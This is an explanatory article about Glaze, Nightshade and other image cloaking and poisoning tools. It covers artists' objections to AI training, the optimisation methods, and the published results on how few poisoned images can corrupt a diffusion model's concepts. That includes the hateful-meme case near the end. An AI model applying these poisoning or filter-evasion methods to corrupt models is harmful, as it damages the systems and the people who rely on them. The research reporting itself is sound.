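# Cloaking and poisoning images as protest against AI, and the side effects on AI safety

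## Why artists alter their images and what the alterations are

Image cloaking and image poisoning are two ways of changing a digital picture so that an AI model trained on it learns something false. The picture looks nearly the same to a person, but a model may treat a watercolour portrait as a Cubist painting, or a cow as a handbag. Artists have had free software for this since March 2023, when a University of Chicago group led by the computer scientists Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng released Glaze. The same group released Nightshade in January 2024. The group says both programs are meant to stop companies and strangers from training image generators on people's work without permission, or at least to make doing so expensive.

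Computer-security researchers knew about such alterations long before artists did, mostly as a weakness of AI systems to be fixed. Since 2023, people with no interest in security research have been making them to protect their work and to protest. They post the altered images on the web, where many other automated systems also process them, and people's safety depends on what some of those systems detect.

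### From scraped pictures to a copied style

An image generator turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Most of the generators that artists worry about are diffusion models. To train one, the developer adds random noise to pictures and has the model identify the noise. After training on enough pictures, the model can start from noise alone and remove it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step, to produce a new picture.

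This takes an enormous number of captioned pictures, which developers found on the web. *Glaze*, the paper behind the program (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), describes the best-known collection, LAION, as five billion images from three billion web pages, each with the short text the page's author supplied for it. Compilers of such collections typically dropped pairs whose text was very short or did not match the picture. They did not filter for copyright or ask the artists.

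A generator of this kind works with features rather than raw pixels. Its encoder first turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers, the features, and pictures that the model registers as alike get similar lists. In the simplified account that Shan and colleagues give, x is a picture, s is its caption, Φ is the encoder and G is the generator. Training adjusts G until its output for the caption, G(s), matches the picture's features, Φ(x). Later, a decoder turns the features that G predicts from a new prompt back into an image. Because the model learns about a picture only through Φ, an alteration that distorts Φ(x) can also distort what G learns.

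At first, imitation was mostly a problem for famous artists. The name of the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski appeared many times in the training data's captions, so a user could ask for a painting in his style. In a talk described in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao said Rutkowski's name was used up to 150,000 times a month on Midjourney. Illustrators with small followings were fairly safe from this because their names rarely appeared in the captions.

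Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a few chosen images, ended that safety. It costs almost nothing compared with the original training. Shan and colleagues found that about 20 pieces by one artist were enough, and that fine-tuning took 18.3 minutes on average on an old consumer graphics card. In the first case to become widely known, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave it away. CivitAI, a marketplace for such models, appeared soon afterwards.

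### What artists object to

While building Glaze, Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, 96% of them full-time or part-time artists. They showed respondents original work by 23 artists beside a model's imitations, and 77% judged the imitations successful or very successful. Of the artists, 97% expected such imitation to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% expected it to discourage students from studying art. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of those, 53% had taken work down or posted less, or expected to, and 55% of that group thought this would significantly harm their careers.

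Many respondents objected less to the existence of AI art than to having their work taken for it without permission or pay. The researchers had not expected this to be the main grievance. One respondent wrote that with consent and payment, "I would have no problem".

The survey is a poor estimate of what the average illustrator thought, because artists who were already campaigning against the generators shared it through their own networks. One of the project's close collaborators, the concept artist Karla Ortiz, was also lead plaintiff in a class action against AI companies. The survey is still a good record of what engaged artists felt at the start.

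Later surveys had similar results and a similar weakness. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, checking portfolios or other proof for those they recruited online. Of these artists, 99% disliked generative AI, 61% reported disruption to their employment or business, and 54% said it had reduced their income. Jiang and colleagues warn that a survey advertised as being about workplace effects probably drew people with complaints. Recruitment alone can't easily explain a figure of 99%, but the figure isn't a precise measure of opinion among all professional artists.

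Money is only part of the motive. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the spring of 2024, only one of whom made a living mainly from art. They spoke of theft and breaches of etiquette. One fan artist compared scraping to tracing another fan's drawing without asking, a long-standing offence, and thought a model trained with consent would be more ethical. Another artist agreed about consent but still worried that people would use the resulting model to make images degrading to others. The interviews show some of the reasons artists object, but the sample is too small to estimate how common those reasons are.

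### Asking, suing and leaving

Artists had other remedies, but most were disappointing. The oldest is robots.txt, a text file in which a website asks automated visitors, called crawlers, to keep away from some or all of its pages. A crawler's operator can ignore the request. Only whoever runs the site controls the file, so an artist who posts on Instagram can't change Instagram's. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) includes a survey of artists, 59% of whom (119 people) had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, 77% of those 119 doubted that AI companies would respect it. The same study found that most AI assistant crawlers did not. Over 97% of the artists surveyed wanted some mechanism that would block crawlers.

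Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers real blocking, and more than a million of its customers had switched it on by July 2025, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). But blocking does nothing about copies that developers already hold, and it doesn't stop someone from saving 20 pictures by hand for fine-tuning. One artist whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed had stopped trusting opt-outs and now shows work only in person.

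Shan and colleagues expected legal action to take years and to be hard to enforce across borders. They were right at least about the delay. In June 2025, more than two years after Glaze came out, London's High Court was still hearing the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion generator. The University of Cambridge also noted a deeper difficulty in a news article that month, which is that copyright protects a specific expression but not a style. An artist could in principle win a case over the copying of particular pictures and still have no claim against imitation of their style.

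The remaining option is to leave the platforms. In the autumn of 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, proposed terms that would let it scrape business account holders' outside websites, including portfolios and online shops, without their permission. Artists feared that Meta would use the material to train generators. Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026), which quotes a CNN report at length, describes a wave of departures. Megan Wimberley, the founder of Cowgirl Artists of America, called for a boycott and began deleting all her Meta accounts. She had come to see the platforms as a source of "free licensing to train their AI". Meta first postponed the terms to 20 November, then on 5 November postponed them indefinitely.

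Some of these artists were already losing business to imitators. The New York artist Andrew Scott wrote to someone who was making AI videos out of his paintings, including one video with 50 million views. The imitator admitted it, stopped following him and carried on, according to a Chinese account of the CNN report, 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026). Leaving these sites could also lose artists business, because the sites were the main way many of them found clients, according to a Ukrainian account, InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram* (2026). Meta's existing terms still apply to those who stay.

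In 2023, Shan and colleagues wrote that artists could either do nothing or remove their work from where customers look for it. Altering the images gives artists another option, because customers can still see the work but it is spoiled as training data.

### How a small change misleads a model

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for its red, green and blue. A perturbation changes those numbers slightly. Random changes of a few steps have very little effect on most models, but computed changes can have a large effect because software with a copy of the encoder can calculate which direction to move each number so that the picture's features shift towards a chosen target. The software makes a small change, recalculates, and repeats. In the notation above, it searches for a change δ that brings Φ(x + δ) close to the features of a quite different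 picture while keeping δ small.

Researchers choose how much an alteration may change an image, and they call this limit the perturbation budget. They may set it in pixel values, so that a budget of 8 lets each value change by at most 8 steps, or by an estimate of how much difference a viewer would notice. A larger budget generally gives a stronger effect but makes the picture uglier, which artists mind.

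The artist does not have the imitator's model, so the method relies on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed against one encoder often works against similar ones. Shan and colleagues first assumed that the artist and the imitator used the same encoder, since most imitators worked with the freely available Stable Diffusion, and later relaxed this assumption.

Researchers use the term "adversarial input" for any input designed to make a model err, whatever the motive. It applies to both a cloaked watercolour and a picture altered to get past a filter for violent images.

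The effect of an altered image depends on whether it is used during a model's training or afterwards. Suppose a website uses a trained model to sort photographs, and it labels a perturbed photograph of a cat as a dog. Security researchers call this evasion. The model is unchanged and will classify the next photograph as well as before. In what they call poisoning, a developer trains a model on many such photographs, which builds the error into the model. Someone who asks that model for a dog months later may get something like a cat, even if their request includes no altered image.

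The artists' tools are meant to disrupt training, but they work by altering a picture in ways that mislead an encoder. The altered picture may therefore also mislead a system that analyzes it without training on it, if that system's encoder is similar enough to the one the tool targets.

### Cloaks, poisons and traps

The tools differ in whom they are meant to affect. A cloak protects one person's images. Glaze, the main example, shifts the apparent style of each picture so that a model fine-tuned on an artist's cloaked work produces a different style when prompted for that artist's. If it works, it thwarts the would-be imitator without affecting other users of the original model.

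Poisoning has a wider effect than cloaking because it can damage a model for everyone who uses it. Nightshade changes what a picture appears to show to a model, and enough such pictures in the training data can corrupt the model's concept of a dog or a hat. Shawn Shan, the lead student author of both papers, told the journalist Jon Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that artists cannot stop a large company from taking their pictures, but they can make it risky. Developers can easily filter out a cat mislabeled as a dog, because the picture and the label disagree, so Nightshade makes a picture that people see as a cat but the model processes as a dog. Developers might learn to detect and discard these pictures too, but Shan was content with that because the artist's work would then stay out of the training data. The tool cannot affect pictures that a company has already collected.

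Traps and false text target crawlers and mostly don't involve images. Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit that a developer released in January 2025, wastes a bot's time and bandwidth by serving it an endless series of linked, generated pages. Other services, such as Poison Fountain, serve text and code that read normally but are wrong.

Cloaking seems to be by far the most popular of these methods, at least in online discussion. Zhang and colleagues identified the actions against AI that people discussed or reported in posts from 25 Reddit communities up to June 2026. In the communities devoted to the dispute over AI, 55.8% of the actions were directed at crawling or training data, mainly through image cloaking. Only 4.6% involved data poisoning. These figures come from posts on one website, and people may discuss a tool without using it.

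### Thirteen million downloads

Glaze began with an email from Kim Van Deun, a fantasy artist who had heard that Zhao's laboratory made a tool against unlawful facial recognition. Van Deun asked whether something similar could protect art. Zhao has said his team was "utterly confused" by the question until they understood what the generators were doing. The team then built Glaze in about three months.

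Glaze was downloaded more than one million times within the year, according to Miranda Redenbaugh, who wrote about the project when it won a prize at a leading security conference in 2023. Many artists' computers were too weak to run the program, so the team added a web version, WebGlaze, according to Claire Fu. The paper on Nightshade came out in October 2023 and the program on 18 January 2024. Zhao told VentureBeat that Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in five days, by which time Glaze had been downloaded 2.2 million times. He asked users to wait to use the two programs together until his team had tested the combination, but artists ran one after the other anyway and accepted the more visible marks.

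By early 2025 the count for Glaze was almost seven million, and by that June the two programs together had reached almost nine million. The latest figure, from the University of Chicago's *Is that song AI-generated?*, is over 13 million for the pair, in more than 160 countries. That page is undated, but it probably dates from December 2025 or later because it mentions ETCH, a nonprofit that The Glaze Project announced that month. Updates to the software have been modest. The Glaze Project lists version 2.1, changed to resist a new attack, and version 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards.

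The number of downloads doesn't measure how many altered images artists have posted. One person may download each new version, or install the program and never use it, while another may cloak a thousand drawings with a single copy. WebGlaze needs no download. VentureBeat cites an official figure of 2.67 million artists in the United States, about a fifth of the download count, so the users are probably spread very widely, and many of the downloads are probably repeats. According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers have barely studied the actual use of Glaze and Nightshade.

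Two questions remain: whether the tools still work after someone who wants the images tries to clean them, and whom else they affect. The better a perturbation survives cleaning and carries over from one model to another, the more likely it is to mislead a system the artist never had in mind. An audience member at Zhao's talk asked whether Nightshade could interfere with older kinds of AI, such as classifiers, and Zhao said it could not. Shan was less definite when Keegan asked what would happen if companies used Nightshade for their own ends, for instance to make a generator draw Teslas whenever someone asks for a luxury car. "There may be some collateral damage", Shan said, but he thought Nightshade was worth it.

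## How a cloak hides an artist's style from a model

The facial-recognition tool that Kim Van Deun had heard about was Fawkes, which Zhao's laboratory published in 2020. Glaze uses the same principle, but the team had to change the method considerably before it worked on paintings.

### From faces to paintings

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) is designed to let people post photographs of themselves without helping a stranger build a system that recognizes them. For a user called Alice, the program draws other people at random from a public collection of faces and picks the one whose features are least like hers. It then alters each of her photographs slightly, so that an encoder gives it features close to that person's. A recognition system trained on these photographs attaches Alice's name to the wrong features. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of her, her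 features don't match the ones the system learned for Alice, so it gives her someone else's name.

In the original tests this worked every time if Alice and the stranger used the same encoder. Cloaks carried over poorly to other encoders until the team computed them on encoders it had trained to resist small perturbations, after which they protected users at least 95% of the time. The team also uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author to three commercial services and tested each service on 32 unaltered ones. Ordinary cloaks always defeated Microsoft's service, defeated Amazon's on 34% of the pictures and never defeated Face++. The improved cloaks defeated all three every time. The commercial test used only one person's face, and other researchers later designed a countermeasure that trains the recognition system on cloaked faces labelled with the right names.

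Fawkes did much worse on art. Shan and colleagues adapted it by giving it an image generator's encoder and using a random painting by another artist as the target. Artists judged the protection successful only 41.0% of the time. A recognition system only has to tell people apart, so its features mostly describe identity. A generator has to rebuild a whole picture, so its features also record the objects, their positions and the colours. Fawkes uses up its perturbation budget shifting all of these, although an artist only needs to shift the style.

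A generator is in one respect easier to mislead with a cloak than a recognition system. A recognition system outputs a name, and a small shift in features may leave the name unchanged. A generator's output varies continuously with the features, so even a partial shift produces a blend of two styles that an imitator may have no use for, such as a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes.

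### Glaze step by step

The team therefore needed a way to aim the perturbation at style alone. No mathematical definition of style was good enough for this, and the features that matter differ between styles. Colour may matter more in Impressionism, for example, and shape more in Cubism. Glaze avoids having to define style by making a second version of the picture that differs from the original mainly in style.

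The program first chooses a target style, T. It averages the features of the artist's pictures and does the same for each candidate style. The experiments used 1,119 candidates, such as "Impressionism painting by Monet". The program ranks them by their distance from the artist's average and picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A style too close to the artist's would be useless, since few people would notice if someone imitating an Impressionist got Fauvist pictures instead.

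Next, the program uses a generator such as Stable Diffusion to repaint the picture in the target style, keeping the subject and composition roughly the same. The artist never posts this copy. The program uses it only as a target for the original's features.

The last step is the search for the perturbation:

minimize over δ: Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

As before, x is the original picture, δ the perturbation and Φ the encoder, so x + δ is the picture the artist will post. Ω(x, T) is the repainted copy, and Dist is the distance between two lists of features. |δ| measures how visible the change is, and p is the perturbation budget. Because x and Ω(x, T) have nearly the same content, their features differ mostly in style, so the search uses most of the budget to change the style features.

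In practice the program turns the limit into a penalty:

minimize over δ: ‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The first term is the squared distance between the two lists of features. LPIPS is a widely used neural-network estimate of how different two images look to a person. The second term is zero while that estimate stays within the budget p. If p is 0.05 and the estimate reaches 0.07, the term adds 0.02 times α, so a large α means a large penalty for exceeding the budget. The program repeats the cycle of small change and recalculation 500 times.

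### What 8/255 means for a pixel

Most other cloaks instead limit how far each pixel value can change, and researchers write the limit as a fraction such as 8/255. If a pixel has red at 200, green at 120 and blue at 40, that limit lets the red range from 192 to 208, the green from 112 to 128 and the blue from 32 to 48. Each value can move by about 3% of the full scale, which is hard to see in a single pixel. But a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and the program can raise or lower each one separately.

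A limit of this kind is simple to state and enforce, but it treats a change in a clear sky the same as one in a tangle of leaves, where a viewer is much less likely to notice it. This is the reason to use a measure like LPIPS, and it is also why Glaze's budget of 0.05 has no exact equivalent in pixel values.

### How Glaze did in 2023

To test Glaze, Shan and colleagues tried to imitate artists' styles themselves. Four working artists each provided 26 to 34 unpublished pieces, and the team added 30 pieces by each of 195 historical artists from the WikiArt collection. They captioned the pictures automatically, added the artist's name to each caption and fine-tuned a generator on 80% of each artist's work. They then used it to generate new pictures in that artist's style.

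The main judges were 1,156 artists from the survey. Participants saw four imitations beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The team counted the top two ratings, "successful" and "very successful", as successes. With Stable Diffusion, the share of successes for the working artists rose from 4.6% without a cloak to 94.3% with Glaze. For the historical artists, whose work was already in the generator's original training data, it rose from 4.2% to 93.3%. As a second check, the team used another model, CLIP, to classify the genre of each imitation. In about 96% of cases, the artist's real genre was not among CLIP's top three predictions.

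The protection still worked fairly well under less favourable conditions. It succeeded in more than 90% of ratings when the artist and the imitator used different encoders, and did about as well against a commercial imitation service whose workings the team did not know. It still succeeded in 87.2% of ratings when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures that the imitator collected. This matters to artists with years of unprotected work online, although an imitator who avoids their newer pictures can still copy the older style.

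These ratings reflect both wrong style and poor image quality. When the team tested a weaker generator, DALL·E-mega, 31.9% of ratings for the working artists counted as successful protection even without a cloak, presumably because the imitations were poor anyway. This may not matter much to an artist, since a poor imitation is no threat, but some of Glaze's success could disappear as generators improve. The figures are also averages over 13 artists' styles, judged by people who wanted protection, and they describe the first version of Glaze against the generators of early 2023.

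### The price in noise and time

A cloak leaves faint marks on the work, often like a texture laid over it. Shan and colleagues showed artists pairs of original and cloaked pictures and asked whether they would post the cloaked one on their own websites. More than 92% were willing at a budget of 0.05, and 94.3% at the lower budget of 0.03. At 0.2 the marks were obvious, but 32.8% would still have posted the picture. Many explained that having their style stolen would be worse, and over 80% said they already posted their work with watermarks or at reduced resolution.

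A stronger cloak worked only slightly better in this test. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the success rate from 93.3% to 96.1%, which helps explain why the team chose 0.05 for its experiments.

Cloaking one picture took 1.2 minutes on average on a good graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. An artist without a graphics card would need about twelve hours to cloak a portfolio of 100 pictures.

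### Other ways to spoil a picture for a model

Glaze replaces one style with another. In the same months of 2023, several research groups published cloaks that don't target a particular style, and most later academic work builds on those.

One approach is to make the picture hard to learn from at all. A diffusion model's error in identifying the noise added to a picture, the denoising loss, is the average of

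‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε is the noise, x_t is the picture after t steps of added noise, and ε_θ is the model's guess. Training adjusts the model to make this error smaller. AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, adjusts the picture to make it larger. At each of 40 steps the program draws some random noise, works out which direction for each pixel value would increase the error, and moves the value by 1/255 that way, up to 8/255 in total. The model then treats the result as an improbable picture.

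Liang and colleagues measured the effect with FID, a score that rises as generated images become less like the real ones. For photographs of airplanes, the score barely changed at the smallest perturbation budget, going from 54.0 with no perturbation to 54.5 at 2/255, but it rose to 116.8 at 4/255 and 186.1 at 8/255. The imitator in this test used textual inversion, which leaves the generator unchanged and only learns a new "word" for the images.

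Fine-tuning is harder to defend against because the generator changes as it trains on the cloaked pictures. In *Anti-DreamBooth*, Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) addressed this by simulating the imitator's training. Their program fine-tunes a copy of the generator on clean pictures and computes perturbations that raise that copy's denoising loss. It then fine-tunes a stand-in for the imitator's model on the perturbed pictures and repeats the process. They designed it to stop people from making fake photographs of a particular person with DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method, and tested it on faces.

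PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, works on the encoder instead. It is meant to keep strangers from editing other people's photographs. The simpler version searches for a perturbation that gives a photograph nearly the same features as another image, such as a plain grey one. The researchers tested it on a picture of two men watching tennis by asking the generator to put the men at a wedding. The generator still drew wedding suits, but the picture had visible flaws. A second version targets the whole generating process, and with it the suits disappeared as well. That version needs so much memory that the researchers could only run it through a few of the generator's steps. Random noise of the same strength hardly affected the edits, which shows that how the perturbation is computed matters far more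 than how strong it is.

Mist aims both to raise the denoising loss and to shift the encoder's output. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, found that this combination worked against more kinds of imitation than earlier cloaks and better survived simple attempts to remove it. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Mist causes more visible damage than Glaze, especially at high strength, and its developers had done less testing with artists.

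*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) compares these four methods under the same conditions. Park, Kang and Ahn cloaked four works by each of 20 artists with a budget of 12/255, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them and measured how closely the output resembled the artist's style. They also timed each method on a current high-end graphics card. The last row is their own method, PDM.

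| Method | Seconds per image | Visible difference (LPIPS) | Style similarity of the imitation (lower is better for the artist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cloak | – | – | 0.379 |
| AdvDM | 11.1 | 0.137 | 0.359 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92.4 | 0.144 | 0.324 |
| Mist | 11.3 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| PhotoGuard | 4.3 | 0.115 | 0.254 |
| PDM | 1.0 | 0.164 | 0.156 |

AdvDM hardly reduced the imitation here, although it was allowed to change the pictures more than in its own successful test. This may be partly because the imitator fine-tuned the generator. Park and colleagues favour the explanation, from earlier work, that if each cloaked picture misleads the model in a different direction, the errors don't add up to anything consistent. On this account, a shared target works better because the model learns the same mistake from every picture. In their experiments, simply raising the denoising loss produced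 the largest errors before fine-tuning but only weak protection after it. Shan and colleagues had similarly advised artists using Glaze to choose the same target style for all their work.

The table also shows that cloaking need not take long. PDM is a small diffusion model trained once to produce perturbations, so it doesn't have to run a new search for each picture. At full strength, its marks are the most visible of the five methods. Turned down to a visible difference of 0.123, it still reduced the style similarity to 0.207, further than any of the older methods did.

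### What an average hides

All these figures are averages over many pictures, so they don't show how well a cloak protects a particular one. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how much protection varies from picture to picture. They cloaked each of 300 artworks, from historical paintings to modern digital art, with six methods at nine strengths, from 2/255 to 18/255. The methods included AdvDM and PhotoGuard but not Glaze. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on each of the 54 cloaked versions of each picture and had it draw a house, a tree, a woman, a city and a boat in the same style.

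They scored the protection from 0 to 1 by comparing three generators:

s = (S_o − S_p) / (S_o − S_b)

S_o, S_p and S_b all measure how closely a generator's imitations resemble the artwork's style. The generator has trained on the original for S_o, on the cloaked version for S_p, and on neither for S_b. Suppose these are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.35. Training on the original would have raised the resemblance by 0.25, and the cloak removed 0.10 of that, so its score is 0.4. Five raters looked at examples and judged the score at which about half of the imitations had lost the style or become too distorted to use. Their median answer on the main style measure was 0.4, with individual answers ranging from 0.35 to 0.60. Kang and colleagues call this the 50% threshold. It is a modest standard, because an imitator can still use about half of the output when a cloak only just meets it.

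Kang and colleagues used a single cloaking method and strength for all the pictures, as existing tools do, with an average visible difference of 0.15. On the main style measure, 17.8% of the artworks fell below the protection threshold. Among the quarter of pictures that needed the strongest cloaks, 48.4% fell below it. A second style measure gave almost the same results, 18.4% and 49.1%. At a stricter threshold, which required about 80% of imitations to be useless, 34.5% of artworks fell short on the main measure even with a more visible cloak.

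Some variation comes from chance, because repeated fine-tuning runs on the same picture differ slightly. But the scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated runs. How visible the cloak was explained little of the variation between artworks. Two artworks with similar texture and equally visible cloaks scored 0.95 and 0.02, so the first was almost fully protected and the second hardly at all.

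Pictures that were hard to protect with one method were usually hard to protect with the others. Detailed texture made protection harder. Pictures from the collection with the most flat design and modern digital art were also harder to protect, and texture did not explain why. Under the main style measure, 44% of them were among the hardest quarter of all pictures. This is a problem for the many digital illustrators who use these tools, because researchers often test cloaks on the historical paintings in WikiArt.

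An artist who relies on the average can therefore add more noise than some pictures need and leave others poorly protected. When Kang and colleagues used one setting for every artwork, the marks were about twice as visible on the easier half as on the harder half. Poor protection is the worse problem, because the artist can't see which pictures have it and a single artwork can be enough to copy a style. If each picture had an independent 17.8% chance of being poorly protected, a portfolio of ten would have an 86% chance of containing at least one such picture, and an imitator could try them one by one.

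The differences remain when a model trains on several pictures together. Kang and colleagues tested 20 portfolios of four or five works, and the single setting left 25.4% of them below the threshold. The exact percentages don't apply to Glaze, which chooses its target style for each artist and limits visible change directly. But Glaze's 93% is also an average, and an artist can't tell from the 2023 evaluation whether a particular drawing is among the exceptions.

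The surest way to test a cloak is to fine-tune a generator on the cloaked picture, but this needs a graphics card and more computing than the cloaking itself. Kang and colleagues built a check called PATINA that takes about 28% as much computing as one fine-tuning run. It gives the picture a brief trial cloak, measures how several existing models respond, and uses this to predict the protection score for all 54 combinations of method and strength. It then chooses the weakest cloak predicted to pass the protection threshold. At the same average visibility, this reduced the share of artworks below the threshold from 17.8% to 3.8%, and from 48.4% to 3.0% among the hardest quarter.

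PATINA's predictions come from experiments on the Stable Diffusion family. Kang and colleagues leave open whether the same patterns hold for newer generators with a different design, such as Flux and Qwen-Image. If PATINA finds no cloak likely to work within the artist's limit on visible noise, it warns the artist, who can then decide whether to post the picture.

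## How poisoned images corrupt what a model learns

An imitator who fine-tunes a generator on 20 of an artist's pictures may have only cloaked ones, but a company that trains a generator from scratch uses hundreds of millions of pictures, nearly all unaltered. Until 2023, most researchers assumed so much unaltered data made large generators practically immune to poisoning. In earlier experiments on image classifiers, attackers had to control about 5% of the training data to plant a hidden trigger, and about 20% to make the model worse overall. One attack on a diffusion model needed half of the data. Even 1% of 600 million pictures is six million, far more than a few artists could alter.

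### Few pictures for each word

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued that the size of the whole training set matters much less than it seems to. A poison aimed at the word "dragon" only has to outweigh the pictures from which the model learns what dragons look like. They called the shortage of such pictures "concept sparsity", where a concept is a word for an object or a style, such as "dog" or "anime".

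To measure the shortage, the researchers counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures that many developers have used to train generators. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. Even words that people often use in prompts were rare. "Night" appeared in 0.22% of the captions, "dragon" in 0.049% and "alien" in 0.0087%. A model also learns about dragons from captions with related words. When the researchers included those captions, the figure for "dragon" rose to 0.104%.

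The collection has about 294,000 pictures for "dragon", or 624,000 if pictures for related words are included. In one of their experiments, the number of poison images needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged 2% of that number. At that rate, someone would need about 12,500 images to corrupt "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on this collection. That is a lot of work for one artist, but only 0.002% of the collection. The same calculation gives about 1,440 images for "alien" and almost 400,000 for "portrait", which has far more related words.

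These calculations extrapolate far from the source of the 2% figure, a model trained on roughly a million pictures. Shan and colleagues also write that a typical concept has thousands of training examples. That matches their own small model, which had an average of 2,260 per concept, but is less accurate for LAION-Aesthetic, where even "alien" has about 52,000.

### Making a poison image

The simplest poison is a wrong caption. Shan and colleagues attached captions about dogs to pictures of cats and added 500 of these pairs to a training set of a million. When they prompted the resulting model for dogs and other concepts attacked the same way, people judged 82% of its pictures wrong. With 1,000 pairs, the figure was 98%. But developers can easily filter out such pairs, and few illustrators want to mislabel their work.

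Nightshade gets the same effect from pictures with correct captions. To make a model draw cows when people ask for cars, for example, the program starts with a large set of captioned car pictures. It uses a generator's text encoder to find the 5,000 whose captions are closest in meaning to "car", then picks from these at random so that a developer can't repeat the selection. A caption that is mostly about a car works better than one about a busy street, because less of the picture's influence on the model goes to other words.

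Next, the program has a generator draw "a photo of a cow" many times. These pictures, called anchors, show very typical cows, and the artist never posts them. Finally, the program pairs each car picture with an anchor and runs the same search as Glaze, with the anchor in place of the repainted copy. The result looks like a car to a person, but its features are close to a cow's. The perturbation budget was 0.07, a little above the 0.05 in the Glaze experiments. Each image took 94 seconds on a graphics card, so a hundred would take about 2.6 hours.

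Much of Nightshade's strength comes from the consistency of its poison images, as with cloaks that share a target. Ordinary pictures of cars differ in angle, background and style, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. The poison images have focused captions and very similar anchors. When the researchers made the poison images with Glaze instead, they needed 800 for a successful attack, about as many as with ordinary images given wrong captions.

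### A hundred images against Stable Diffusion XL

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures, which took eight days on a powerful graphics card each time. The other three were finished models: Stable Diffusion 2, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion XL, which was then the newest of its family. Developers often update a finished model with new data rather than start again, so the researchers continued the training of these three on 100,000 new pictures plus the poison. (An appendix to the paper gives 50,000.)

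The researchers attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 styles) and generated 1,000 pictures of each with the poisoned models. CLIP, the model that classified genres in the Glaze tests, then sorted the pictures by object or style. The researchers counted the attack as successful when CLIP classified a picture as something other than the requested concept, which happened with less than 8% of the pictures from clean models. They also had 185 people rate how well the pictures matched the prompts.

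With 50 poison images, the success rate was 70% to 80%, and with 200 it was above 84% on every model. On Stable Diffusion XL, 100 images gave 85% and 200 gave 96%. Some attacks needed fewer than 100, and one that turned cars into cows was likely to succeed with 50. Many of the pictures that CLIP accepted as correct were bad, such as a dog with six legs. After 25 poison images, people considered only 40% of the pictures CLIP accepted usable.

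A hundred poison images were probably enough to corrupt a concept because the update was small. The finished models had originally learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures, but the update used none of these. It used 100,000 new pictures. If they had about the same mix of subjects, only about 160 of them related to a typical concept, not many more than the hundred poison images. A company that updates its model on a hundred million pictures would have about a thousand times as many clean ones for each concept, and a hundred poison images would probably do very little.

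Some other findings favour the poisoner more. Images computed with one of the four generators still worked on the others, with success rates of 72% to 90% when 200 poisoned images were used. Longer and odder prompts, such as a dog in the Amazon rainforest, made almost no difference to the success rate. After the researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

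### Spread to other words

Poisoning the word "dog" also damages related words, so a developer can't get around it by replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in every prompt. Shan and colleagues measured how far each word's text features were from those of the poisoned word. On their scale, words closer than about 4.8 count as related in meaning. The table gives the share of wrong pictures from Stable Diffusion XL.

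| Distance from the poisoned word | Words in this group | 100 poison images | 200 poison images | 300 poison images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned word itself | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The results in the last row are no worse than a clean model's, so the poison didn't affect the great majority of words. Distance between words doesn't capture every connection, though. When the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed at "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist, although the prompt contains no word close to "fantasy". In a larger test with 195 artists, 200 poison images aimed at an art style spoiled at least 91% of the pictures the models made when prompted with the names of artists who worked in that style. Someone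 who wants to protect one artist's name could therefore poison the whole style, making the model worse for everyone who uses it for that style.

Damage can spread much further under other conditions. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on hateful memes and captioned each one "a photo of a cat". Twenty were enough to make the model draw something very like the meme when asked for a cat. Five were enough for one antisemitic caricature, but the model then also drew versions of it when asked for a dog, a truck or an airplane.

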